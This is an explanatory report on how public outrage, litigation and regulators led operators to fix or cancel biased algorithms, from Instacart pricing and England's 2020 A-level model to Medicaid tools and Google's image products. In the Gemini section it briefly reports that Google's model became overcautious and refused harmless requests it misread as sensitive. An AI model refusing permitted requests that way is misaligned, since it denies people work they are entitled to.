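*FTC launches inquiry into Instacart’s AI-led pricing tool* (Vimal, 2025) reports that the FTC had sent a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information. Such a demand does not mean that a company has broken the law, and many of these investigations end without enforcement, according to Retail Insight Network. Instacart stopped the tests without being ordered to, 13 days after the investigation was published and five days after the news about the FTC.

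Several parties have claimed credit for the end of Instacart's price tests. Instacart said it had listened to its customers. Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) credits research, public outcry and the threat of FTC action. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Statement After Instacart Ended All Item Price Tests* quotes Chuck Schumer, their leader, saying the decision came after "I sounded the alarm". Each had an interest in its own version, since the company would rather look responsive than frightened, and campaigners and politicians need results to show their supporters.

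The investigation and the reaction to it almost certainly caused the withdrawal, since Instacart gave the reaction as its reason and the tests were a service it provided to shops. Customers' anger is much harder to separate from the threat of official action, because both came within eight days. The two may also have worked together, as Groundwork Collaborative says Instacart's share price plummeted in response to the FTC investigation. If so, outrage that might not have worried investors by itself may have done so through its effect on the regulator.

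Instacart removed a feature, but shops can still charge different prices in different branches and test discounts and promotions on Instacart's customers.

Instacart paid nothing over the price tests. On 18 December, the day after the news of the investigation, it agreed to refund $60 million to customers in a settlement with the FTC, but that was a separate case about delivery fees and subscriptions.

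### New rules after Instacart

In January 2026, a month after the investigation, Maryland's governor and legislative leaders proposed a law against personalised grocery prices, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Maryland Enacts Food Sector Personalized Pricing Law* (2026). Inside Privacy's *Maryland Enacts Law on Personalized Food Pricing* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 28 April and that it took effect on 1 October. On 23 July, New Jersey's governor signed a ban that ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) calls one of the strongest in the country. New York's city council also approved a ban, covering goods and services in general, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

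These laws may not have covered the practice that caused the anger. Maryland's bill prohibited setting a price for a particular consumer "based on the consumer's personal data", according to Customer Experience Dive. Instacart says its tests never used personal data. If that is true, the law would not have stopped them. Maryland's retailers protested that they charged everyone the same and that the law addressed a problem that did not exist. Consumer Reports, whose investigation had helped to start the debate, criticized the law's loopholes for industry and weak enforcement in its statement on the signing (Consumer Reports, 2026).

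The outrage also only partly explains the laws, because legislators and regulators were already interested in the subject. New York State's law, which requires companies to disclose when they use personal data to set prices, took effect in November 2025, before the Instacart investigation came out. The FTC had studied firms that sell pricing tools in 2024. The outrage may well have brought Maryland's law forward. Consumer Reports says that the state's governor championed the law after its investigation, and the dates are consistent with that.

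Federal officials have moved more slowly. On 19 August 2026 the FTC published a proposed policy for comment. According to the House Oversight Committee (2026), the policy would treat it as potentially unfair or deceptive for a company to use personal data to set prices without clearly disclosing it, if consumers reasonably expect the price not to depend on such data. The committee, which had opened its own inquiry, asked the FTC in September for a briefing. The proposal relies on a law the FTC already enforces, and it would require disclosure rather than ban the practice. Groundwork Collaborative's *Groundwork’s President and CEO Reacts to FTC’s New Personalized Pricing Enforcement Proposal* (2026) links the proposal to the Instacart investigation only by noting that the proposal came afterwards.

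In October, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber, Delta and Walmart, to explain within 45 days how they set prices and, in some cases, workers' pay. James stresses that the orders are part of a study, which the FTC can conduct without suspecting wrongdoing, and that the agency had announced no findings and no timetable for publishing them.

### India questions Meta

Indian officials took up a complaint about an algorithm without needing a public outcry. Facebook briefly took down a video that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had posted on 23 July 2026. *Algorithms under scanner* (Singh, 2026) reports that Meta, Facebook's owner, blamed an automated filter that had wrongly flagged the video as fake or edited. Meta restored the video and said the removal was a mistake.

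On 3 August, 11 days after the date of the video, a parliamentary committee questioned Meta's representatives about possible bias in what its algorithms remove and promote. The committee and the government also asked for a complete technical record of events from the first report of the problem until the video was back. Meta said it was willing to review and change its algorithms and would share details with the Home Ministry. Singh reports no order, penalty or change to the system.

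The committee had little evidence of bias. Its chairman compared established parties, which had reached about 23 million people, with newer protest groups, some of which had reached 27 million, and suggested that Meta's rules might favour new or provocative content. These figures alone can't show what the algorithm favours, because posts can also reach more people when more people want to read and share them. Members of parliament also have a stake in the answer, since these groups compete with their parties for attention.

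Singh describes complaints from officials rather than from an angry public, so the case does not show that outrage works. It does support the prediction about who gets heard, because a prime minister can get a parliamentary committee's attention without thousands of retweets.

### Changes before any order

The table compares the three cases. "None reported" means that the sources above describe nothing of the kind.

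| | Apple Card | Instacart | Meta in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint or incident | 7 November 2019 | 9 December 2025 | Video of 23 July 2026 |
| Official inquiry | Announced 9 November 2019 | Reported 17 December 2025 | Hearing on 3 August 2026 |
| First change | Two limits raised and six-month wait dropped within days | Price tests ended 22 December 2025 | None reported, apart from restoring the video |
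| Negotiated change | Help for rejected applicants, June 2020 | None reported | Meta offered to review its algorithms |
| Order to change the system | None | None reported | None reported |
| Penalty | None | None for the price tests | None reported |
| New law | None reported | Maryland and New Jersey, 2026 | None reported |

Both American companies, Goldman Sachs and Instacart, acted before any regulator ordered them to change. Counting only orders and fines would therefore understate the effect of escalation to officials. An inquiry takes up a company's time, adds legal fees, exposes its records and may end in a penalty, so the company has good reason to settle the matter early by giving up something it can do without. Goldman Sachs could easily drop a waiting period, and Instacart could still make money from deliveries without testing prices.

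Early concessions also let a company choose what to give up, and it may choose whatever attracted the most criticism rather than what did the most harm.

### Viral complaints and quiet harms

The main objection to relying on outrage is that it takes regulators' time away from people who suffer more and complain less. The Apple Card case offers some support for this. Most of the people who complained to New York's regulator had previously had no trouble getting credit, and nearly all complained because their result surprised them. Someone banks had always turned down would have had less reason to be surprised, and perhaps less reason to complain.

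Many people also can't see that they have lost anything, so they don't post about it. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* quotes an ACLU lawyer on the difficulty of finding plaintiffs for a complaint about Facebook, which let employers show advertisements for jobs such as driving only to men. "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing," she says.

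Routine inspections can find problems that nobody has complained about in public. The unit that analysed the Apple Card data also examines the other banks with a New York charter. In a single year it found and corrected poor training in fair lending, weak safeguards for outside firms involved in lending, and staff with too much freedom in judging loan applications. None of these is likely to go viral. By contrast, the Apple Card outcry, the most famous of the period, turned up no violation. This is a good reason not to let public outcry replace routine inspections, although it is not a fair test of the two methods, since the inspections covered many institutions and the outcry only one.

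People other than those harmed can raise the alarm. No single Instacart customer could have known that others were paying less, and it took three organisations and several hundred volunteers to find out. Similarly, in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by "ethnic affinity", in effect their race. Facebook first defended the categories. Three months later it removed them for advertisements about housing, credit and jobs, ostensibly over concerns about discrimination, as Katyal describes. The first fix had not ended discrimination in Facebook's advertising, since the ACLU filed a complaint in September 2018 about job advertisements shown only to men.

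A viral case can also lead officials to related problems that get less attention. The FTC's study of prices also covers pay for drivers and delivery workers, who may get different offers depending on how they use their phones or which jobs they have accepted before. Rowe and colleagues found that gig workers had been complaining on Reddit about unequal and unpredictable pay, but these complaints drew far less attention than grocery prices did. In India, committee members used the hearing about the prime minister's video to ask why material about the sexual exploitation of women and children often stays online.

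These replies have limits. Investigations like the one into Instacart take money and staff, and someone has to decide which harms to pursue. Official attention to a related problem is also only a start, as the FTC has yet to announce any findings about gig workers' pay. Regulators could reduce the problem by reserving some staff for routine inspections, choosing which systems to inspect by how much harm they could do, and treating viral complaints as one source of leads among several.

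## Government algorithms: protest, lawsuits and cancelled systems

Critics of a biased government algorithm have to persuade the government to correct itself, while critics of a company's algorithm can hope that a regulator will step in. People subject to a government algorithm also start with less information and fewer choices than a company's customers. Those who need unemployment benefit or home care can't get it from a competitor, and they often don't know that an algorithm helped decide their case, whereas a Twitter user could test the site's cropping tool in a minute and leave if she disliked the result.

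*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) examines 61 automated systems that authorities in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Most governments do not tell the public where they use such systems, and many of the 61 became widely known only when journalists reported on them. A few cities, including Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York, publish registers of their algorithms. Elsewhere, public anger usually starts only after a journalist, lawyer or auditor finds the system.

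England's school exam grades in 2020 were an exception. Everybody knew about the algorithm, and everybody got its results on the same day.

### How the A-level algorithm set grades

Pupils in England take A-levels at 18, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. In March 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of COVID-19. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have got and to rank the pupils in each subject.

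The teachers' generous grades would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Ofqual also worried that pupils with cautious teachers would lose out to pupils with optimistic ones. It therefore used a statistical model to replace the teachers' grades, except in small groups, where it gave those grades more weight. The model calculated how many of each grade a school should get in a subject and assigned them to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them.

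For each grade, it predicted the share of a school's pupils who would get that grade or better:

predicted share = past share + match rate × (forecast for this year's pupils − forecast for past pupils)

Ofqual calculated the past share from the school's results in the subject over the previous three years. It based both forecasts on pupils' results in GCSEs, the exams they take at 16, and on the national relationship between GCSE and A-level results. If that year's pupils had better GCSE results than their predecessors, the school's prediction went up. The match rate was the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results Ofqual could find, so incomplete records made the correction smaller.

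Ofqual gave the example of a school with 35 pupils in a subject. Over three years, 95.5% of the school's pupils had got at least an E, the lowest pass. The forecasts were 97.5% for the new pupils and 95.9% for the earlier ones, and the match rate was 0.89:

95.5% + 0.89 × (97.5% − 95.9%) = 96.9%

That left 3.1% of the pupils, or about one in 35, to fail. The pupil ranked last got a U, for "ungraded", because four of the 89 pupils who took the subject before her had failed. Her teachers might have expected a D, but the calculation did not use their grade. A final step could still move pupils close to a grade boundary, to bring the national results into line.

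The same arithmetic limited the grades of strong pupils. If a school had never had an A* in a subject and its new pupils' GCSE results were no better than those of earlier pupils, the model predicted no A* in that subject for any pupil at the school.

FFT Education Datalab's *A-Level results 2020* (2020) describes a real school with 27 pupils taking a subject that nobody there had failed from 2017 to 2019. The 2020 group apparently had weaker GCSEs, so the model predicted that 2.3% would fail. That is less than one pupil, since one in 27 is 3.7%, but somebody still got a U. The school also got only one A*, although 12.5% of its earlier pupils had earned one.

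### Who lost grades

Pupils received their results on 13 August 2020. The model had lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 grades that teachers submitted and raised 2.2%, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). About 184,000 pupils, or two in three, had at least one grade lowered.

The table shows how this differed by type of school. Academies and comprehensives are state schools, and further education colleges mainly teach vocational courses. "Final" means the grades pupils received after the government changed its mind.

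| | Entries in small groups | Grades lowered | A or A*, 2019 | A or A*, algorithm | A or A*, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools | 8.3% | 33.8% | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Academies | 4.4% | 39.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% |
| Comprehensives | 5.4% | 41.2% | 19.5% | 22.1% | 32.7% |
| Sixth-form colleges | 0.6% | 39.8% | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |
| Further education colleges | 5.9% | 45.6% | 12.3% | 13.7% | 23.9% |

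Private schools gained most from the algorithm at the top grades. Ofqual attributed the differences mainly to how many small groups each type of school had, because pupils in those groups kept their teachers' generous grades. Sixth-form colleges teach large classes and gained almost nothing.

*A level results 2020* (Carr, 2020) reported that Ofqual's own figures also showed poorer pupils were more likely to have had their grades lowered. Ofqual replied in *Annex Q* (2020) that the pattern depended on the grade. Among pupils with an A or A*, richer pupils lost more, while at lower grades poorer pupils did. Ofqual maintained that it had found no evidence of systematic bias against disadvantaged pupils.

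The two sides were partly answering different questions. Ofqual wanted to know whether its method had added to the inequality already present in exam results, while its critics compared the algorithm's grades with the teachers'. If teachers had been more optimistic about poorer pupils, those pupils' grades would fall further below the teachers' grades even if the method had not added to inequality. But the method's design put strong pupils at schools with weak records at a disadvantage, whatever the averages for rich and poor pupils were.

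Ofqual had also tested the model on the 2019 results. In 51 of 55 subjects, the model came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of pupils. These figures exclude schools with fewer than ten pupils in the subject. That may be good for a statistical forecast, but a pupil can lose a university place over a single grade.

### Why the government gave way in four days

The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the results "robust" and "dependable", as Pi and colleagues note. Pupils protested in the streets, and some threatened to sue. On 17 August the authorities abandoned the system and offered redress, announcing that every pupil would get the higher of the teachers' grade and the algorithm's. Officials resigned, and parliament held an inquiry.

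Outrage almost certainly caused the reversal. The reaction had changed between Thursday and Monday, but the model had not, and Ofqual already knew how many grades the model had lowered because it published the figures on results day. Among other pressures, there were legal threats, and Scotland's government had dropped a similar system six days earlier. GCSE results, based on much the same method, were due later that week and would have angered many more families.

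Several things made the campaign unusually fast. Because all the pupils got their grades on the same day, nobody had to spend months finding other victims. The harm was personal and easy to explain to a reporter, and everyone knew that Ofqual and the government were responsible. Universities were about to fill their places, so a correction in the autumn would have come too late for many. Above all, the exam boards had held the teachers' grades since June, so the government could replace the algorithm without collecting new information.

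After the reversal, the share of grades at A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019, so a 2020 grade was weaker evidence of ability. The reversal also did not narrow the gap between private schools and comprehensives at A or above, which was 24 points in 2019, 27 under the algorithm and 28 in the final grades. At C or above, the gap narrowed from 16 points in 2019 to 10. The protesters stopped schools' past results from affecting pupils' grades, but they did not remove the advantage of private schools, and could not reasonably have been expected to in four days.

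### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents waited years for a similar admission. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly ordered families to repay childcare benefits. Its algorithm selected applications for closer checks and treated dual nationality as a risk factor, according to Pi and colleagues. Officials then applied strict rules under which a family could lose its whole benefit over a small mistake.

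The parents complained and appealed, mostly individually, to an authority that already suspected them of fraud. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families. Journalists at the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw then uncovered more, and members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept demanding answers from ministers.

An audit confirmed the discrimination in 2019, and a parliamentary inquiry followed. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, though Rutte won the election two months later. Pi and colleagues write that compensation and reforms have been under way since 2021.

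Differences from the A-levels case help explain the delay. Dutch families received their demands at different times, so each could think it was the only one in trouble. They had nothing like the teachers' grades to show what the right decision would have been, and they could not see that nationality had played a part. The government also had no list of correct decisions to fall back on, so it had to reassess each family's claim.

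Mass outrage came only after parents, journalists and politicians had established the facts, so it can't have led to their discovery. But it probably made the inquiry's findings much harder for the government to survive. A resignation is a poor measure of success, because it does not return any money to the families.

People often confuse this scandal with SyRI, another Dutch system from the same years. From 2014, the social affairs ministry used SyRI to combine data from different government bodies and flag people who might be committing fraud. Civil rights groups sued the state, and in February 2020 judges in The Hague ruled that SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how it worked. The ruling ended SyRI but did not help the parents, whose dispute was with the tax authority over a different algorithm.

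### Oregon drops a screening tool

Oregon officials abandoned a child welfare algorithm after bad publicity about the tool it was based on, from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on Oregon's child abuse hotline had used the algorithm's risk score to help decide which families to investigate. In spring 2022 the Associated Press reported that the Pennsylvania tool had at first flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory neglect investigations. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, then asked state officials about racial bias.

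On 19 May, weeks after the story, the Oregon agency told staff that it would stop using its algorithm at the end of June (Ho and Burke, 2022, *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*). The agency said it wanted to reduce disparities in which families it investigated.

Wyden took the decision as a sign that the agency was listening, but the timing is weak evidence that the story caused the change. A spokesman said that officials had been considering a change for a long time and that the algorithm would not work with their new screening process, which many other child welfare agencies already used. His account is believable because an agency is unlikely to choose a new statewide process in a few weeks. However, he would not explain why Oregon had replaced the algorithm or what disparities the state had found. The story may have affected when the agency acted, or how much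 it talked about race when it did.

It is also unclear how biased Oregon's tool was. Its designers used different data from the Pennsylvania tool's and added a "fairness correction". Ho and Burke describe questions from journalists, researchers and a senator, but no campaign by the families. Parents under investigation have good reason to keep quiet in public, since they could lose their children.

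### Home care in Arkansas

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to decide how many hours of home care to give disabled and elderly people on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the home-care programme faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by one of the lawyers at the charity Legal Aid of Arkansas who fought the change. Some people with conditions such as cerebral palsy and quadriplegia stood to lose between a fifth and half of their care.

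Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, was due to have her care cut from 46 hours a week to 35. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, was due to have his cut from 56 to 32. Both needed almost constant care, according to the lawsuit described in Davis's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. Officials defended the algorithm as more objective than human assessors. Johnson and colleagues recount that one person on the programme asked the state to turn the algorithm off, but getting that done took more than two years and a second lawsuit.

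- May 2016: Jacobs and Ledgerwood sue in federal court. Ledgerwood leaves the case after winning an appeal within the agency.
- Autumn 2016: the federal judge rules that the state did not properly explain the cut to Jacobs. She dies 11 days later, aged 90.
- January 2017: Ledgerwood and six others sue in a state court, arguing that officials did not properly notify the public before using the algorithm.
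- May 2018: the state judge agrees and orders Arkansas to stop using it.
- 2019: Arkansas introduces a replacement, and three people sue over the loss or reduction of their care.
- August 2023: Legal Aid announces a settlement of that case.

Neither of the first two cases established that the algorithm was unfair. The federal judge refused to block the assessment tool and rejected Jacobs's claim that the state lacked clear standards for its decisions, as Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016) records. The state judge's order did not stop officials from bringing the algorithm back once they had announced rules for it, even under an emergency procedure, according to the Associated Press (2018). The lawyers won because the state had not explained a decision or consulted the public, which is easier to prove than a fault in a formula.

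Publicity played a supporting part. Legal Aid held workshops and made videos of its clients' lives, which at least 30,000 people saw, and a local television journalist made a three-part series. According to the lawyer, the coverage forced the state to correct errors in the algorithm and kept legislators interested. The legislature eventually told the state to get rid of the system. The court order stopped the algorithm, and the pressure on legislators plausibly made it harder to bring back, though the lawyer has reason to praise his own campaign.

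The replacement was simpler but still used algorithms, and it classified 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care, according to the same lawyer's sequel, *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. Many lost their care before they had a chance to appeal. Legal Aid had told the state more than 20 times that this was illegal.

The federal judge made the state pay Legal Aid $75,780 for 378.9 hours of work on the Jacobs case and about $8,000 for taking sworn testimony, a total of $83,787. Legal Aid had asked for twice as much for its lawyers' time, but the judge noted that it had lost some of its claims and done some unnecessary work. *Disabled Arkansans obtain settlement, program improvements in lawsuit against DHS officials* (Albarado, 2023) reports that the later settlement cost the state $460,000. Each of the three plaintiffs got $120,000, and Legal Aid got $100,000 for legal expenses.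 These sums don't include the state-court case that stopped the algorithm.

Legal Aid represents its clients for free and gets most of its money from the federal government. People poor enough for Medicaid could hardly have paid a lawyer, so without a charity to represent them they would probably have had to accept the cuts.

The settlement also required the state to improve the programme for all of the roughly 11,000 people then on it, not just the three plaintiffs, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023). Pi and colleagues add that the state must give a detailed explanation to people whose care it reduces in future.

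### Idaho's unfinished victory

A similar dispute in Idaho has lasted twice as long. In 2012 the ACLU sued over a formula that set Medicaid budgets for disabled people, and the state claimed the formula was a trade secret. Pi and colleagues describe how the plaintiffs shifted from attacking the formula directly to arguing that the state had given people no real chance to challenge their cuts.

In a 2017 settlement, Idaho promised to replace the formula and strengthen people's right to appeal, but it failed to do so on time. In March 2025 a court found the state's health department in contempt and appointed an official to supervise it. The work was still incomplete in 2026, 14 years after the first lawsuit.

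A court order or settlement is more binding than a promise to angry citizens, but somebody has to keep checking that the state complies. The government in England could keep its promise by issuing grades it already had, while Idaho had to build a new way of assessing disabled people's needs, and the old problem continued with each year of delay.

Missouri published a new algorithm for deciding who qualified for care before using it, so outsiders could look for errors early. Legal aid groups and an audit found serious ones, and officials postponed the launch until October 2024. Some people still lost benefits, but fewer than early projections had suggested. Pi and colleagues list the result as a repair.

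Lawsuits against other states have continued. In May 2026 the National Health Law Program reported that it had joined a lawsuit against Nebraska over a new assessment system whose algorithm cuts home care.

### Why governments cancel systems

Redden and colleagues found their 61 cases by asking experts and searching news reports, official documents and websites. Half of the cancellations came after the system was in use. Another 18 were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, that mostly came before any known use. The researchers also studied 12 cases in detail and interviewed 23 people.

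They recorded every factor that seemed to have contributed to each decision, so the numbers add up to more than 61.

| Factor | Cases |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
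| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with purchasing or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The supplier withdrew the system | 3 |

Poor performance was the most common factor, appearing in about half of the cases. Officials' own concerns about privacy or fairness appeared in only about a fifth. This suggests that critics of a biased algorithm should also check whether it works, because officials who don't accept that it is unfair may still object to paying for it if it doesn't work. The real difference may be smaller, though, since officials explaining a cancellation may find it less embarrassing to admit that a system was ineffective than that it discriminated.

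The figure for legal action can also mislead. In nine of the 19 cases, a city council banned facial recognition or predictive policing, usually after years of campaigning. Only about ten cases involved lawsuits or formal complaints. Those were still important, particularly in welfare, where city councils less often made the decision to cancel a system.

The study does not show how likely protest or press criticism is to succeed, because it includes only systems that authorities cancelled, paused or banned and leaves out those that survived the same criticism. The researchers also found some of their cases through the media, which makes media coverage look more common than it would in a complete list. Cases had more than two factors on average, and one may have led to another. A newspaper investigation may have prompted a lawsuit, for example, or the other way round, and the count doesn't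 show which mattered more.

Some governments have kept using faulty systems despite criticism. Australia's "robodebt" system wrongly accused thousands of people of being overpaid benefits and left them to prove otherwise. It ran for nearly four years despite critical reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. A Michigan system that wrongly accused people of benefit fraud also continued long after its errors were known. Lawsuits eventually helped end both practices, but by then people had suffered bankruptcy, illness and family breakdown. The accused had little political power, and many in the public may have found it easy to believe they had cheated.

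A government can also test a system before critics force it to. The German state of Baden-Württemberg asked independent researchers to evaluate PRECOBS, software that predicts where burglaries will happen, while the police were still trying it out. The evaluation contributed to the state's decision not to adopt it.

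## Whether the announced fix removes the bias and lasts

Operators usually announce a fix before anyone outside has tested it. Few of the people who complained are likely to check it later, since most participants in the disputes Li and colleagues studied posted only once. The fix may block the visible symptom but leave the cause in place, or it may overcorrect and create a new fault. An operator that abandons a system may bring it back under another name. Decisions the system made before the fix may also stand.

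### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

After Google Photos labelled the programmer Jacky Alciné and a friend "gorillas" in 2015, Google apologised and said the app would stop applying that label, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). An executive also promised longer-term work on how the app words labels for people and how it recognises dark-skinned faces.

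Google dealt with the label by blocking the word "gorilla" in 2015. When Wired looked at the app again in 2018, Google confirmed that the block was still in place and that it had also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", according to DIYPhotography's *There, I fixed it*. The New York Times tested the app again in May 2023 with 44 pictures of people, animals and objects. PetaPixel reports that the app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the pictures showed primates. Apple's photo app had much the same gap. It found a "gorilla" only where the word appeared in a picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape.

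Google told the newspaper that the benefit of labelling apes and monkeys "does not outweigh the risk of harm". There is a reasonable argument for this. Even if the software made the mistake in only one photograph of a person in ten million, it would make 100 mistakes in a billion such photographs, and one screenshot is enough to start another scandal. Users lose little more than the ability to search their pictures for apes and monkeys. By the first section's standard, Google removed a small feature, and this did stop this particular insult.

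The block on searches for gorillas did not show that the software had become better at recognising dark-skinned people. It makes any improvement harder to detect, because the search now returns nothing whether or not the underlying model has improved.

Outsiders could examine other Google products more easily. Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes tests of Google Vision, an online service that labels images, by the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch. When the testers darkened the skin of cartoon characters, the service in most cases labelled the character as an animal instead of a human. Google called the result "unacceptable" and said several teams were investigating. The test was informal, with no count of the cartoons, and Google Vision may not use the same model as Google Photos. But changing only the skin colour is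 a good way to isolate its effect.

AlgorithmWatch had found a similar fault in 2020, when Google's software labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer a "gun" and the same hand with a light overlay a "tool". Google apologised and began showing the "gun" label only when the software's confidence score was high. That should make false "gun" labels rarer for everybody, but it doesn't make the software treat light and dark hands alike. The British police software had the same weakness at its stricter threshold.

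In 2012 the scholar Safiya Umoja Noble wrote that the first result for "Black girls" on Google's search engine was a pornographic site. Such sites soon disappeared from the results, but The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, later found signs that Google had not fixed the underlying problem in its algorithms.

Blocking one word also doesn't stop the software from making a similar mistake with another. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), the photographer William Damien describes searching an iPhone for "dog" and getting a portrait of a Ghanaian grandmother, Anna, among the pictures of dogs. Apple gave users no way to report the error, so the portrait would come up in every such search unless Damien deleted it. The portrait was one of several of Anna in the collection, and Damien had deliberately emphasised the dark tones of her skin. This case can't show how often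 Apple's software makes the mistake, or whether it does so more often with Black people. Damien asked only for a button to mark a result as wrong and the option of sending the picture to Apple.

It is unclear whether Google Photos still blocks searches for primates in 2026. Google has added a search feature called Ask Photos, which runs on its Gemini AI model, and users complain that it performs poorly (Shah, 2026, *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*). A search for a monkey could therefore fail because Google blocks the word or because the search feature works badly. Google does seem to restrict other words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user whose searches for "cannabis" and "marijuana" returned nothing, while "hemp" brought up the pictures.

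### Gemini's pictures of people

Google's attempt to prevent one kind of bias in Gemini, its chatbot, created another. Earlier image generators tended to show certain people, such as doctors or managers, as white men, so Google tuned Gemini to show a wider range. In February 2024, about three weeks after Gemini began making pictures of people, users shared historically false results, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. The pictures often downplayed or left out white people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Google paused all pictures of people on Thursday 22 February, the same week the false results went viral.

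Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice-president, gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The tuning that made Gemini show a range of people did not allow for requests where a range was wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it misread them as sensitive.

How varied the people should be depends on the request. Someone who asks for football players has left their ethnicity open, so a variety of people makes sense. Someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" has specified it, and someone who asks for a German soldier in 1943 has implied it. Open requests are the ones that reveal the original bias, and a company that tested its repair only on those would have concluded that the repair worked.

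The outrage almost certainly caused the pause. Google had launched the feature only weeks before, no regulator had ordered it to stop, and the company gave the bad pictures as its reason. The pause was easy because Google could turn off pictures of people and leave the rest of Gemini running. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the bias was "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch procedures, thorough evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail).

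Six months later, on 28 August 2024, Google announced that pictures of people would return with a newer image model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers who wrote in English. Gemini still would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or pictures of children. Google said it had improved its tests, but did not give error rates from before and after the fix. Outsiders could retry the publicised requests, but they could not tell how often the new version failed on others. Raghavan had warned in February that Gemini would sometimes still produce embarrassing or offensive results.

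### PredPol changes its name

PredPol sold American police departments software that predicted where crimes would happen, so officers could patrol there. EFF, a US digital rights group that wants cities to ban such software, argues it sends police back to neighbourhoods they already watch too closely.

The mechanism is a feedback loop. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but the police send 60 patrols to the first and 30 to the second. If each patrol records one crime, the data will show twice as much crime in the first. Software that divides patrols in proportion to recorded crime will then recommend the same split, and the police will never learn that the neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime. A company can weaken the loop by using only crimes that residents report. But as EFF points out, people call the police more often in some neighbourhoods than in others,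 so the predictions can still be skewed.

Some departments dropped PredPol. The Los Angeles police, who had helped develop it, stopped using it in April 2020. Campaigners had opposed it for years, but the police chief blamed the cost of the pandemic, so it's hard to say how much the campaign contributed. In June 2020 the city council of Santa Cruz, California, where police had been among the first to try the software, banned predictive policing. Johnson and colleagues list PredPol among the systems that some operators abandoned and others kept, and according to EFF, around 38 cities were using it in 2021.

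In 2021 the company changed its name to Geolitica. In 2023 SoundThinking, which sells the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, took over parts of it, including its engineering team. SoundThinking had already bought a competing product, HunchLab, in 2018 and, according to EFF, announced then that it would offer predictive policing as an add-on to its gunshot detection.

More than 100 law enforcement agencies had links to ShotSpotter when EFF wrote about the sale. A city that had dropped PredPol after a public argument could therefore end up with similar software from a company it was already paying, perhaps without another argument. EFF does not name a city where this has happened, and a later product may work differently from the one people protested. Cancelling a contract ends one customer's use of one product, while a ban on predictive policing also covers products with a new name or owner.

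### Facebook's housing advertisements

Facebook took more than six years to introduce a system meant to correct bias in who saw its housing ads, partly because the first complaint concerned only one of the two steps that determine who sees an ad. In the first step, called targeting, an advertiser describes an audience. In the second, called delivery, Facebook's algorithm decides which members of that audience see the ad, partly by predicting who will respond to it. The first complaint, ProPublica's October 2016 investigation into Facebook's "ethnic affinity" categories, was about targeting.

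Facebook's removal of these categories, which Katyal describes, did not work. In November 2017 ProPublica repeated its test by buying dozens of advertisements for rental housing and asking Facebook not to show them to groups such as African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every advertisement, nearly all within three minutes. It called this a failure of enforcement.

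The table shows what came before each change.

| Date | What Facebook did | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Announced limits on ethnic categories in housing, credit and job advertisements | Publicity: ProPublica's first investigation |
| November 2017 | Suspended the exclusion of users by ethnic category | Publicity: ProPublica's second test |
| July 2018 | Signed a binding agreement to stop advertisers excluding people by race or religion | Legal: investigation by Washington State's attorney general |
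| March 2019 | Agreed to end targeting by age, sex and postcode for housing, credit and job advertisements | Legal: lawsuits by civil rights groups and others |
| June 2022 | Agreed to change how it delivers housing advertisements | Legal: federal lawsuit |
| January 2023 | Introduced the new delivery system | Legal: required by the federal settlement |

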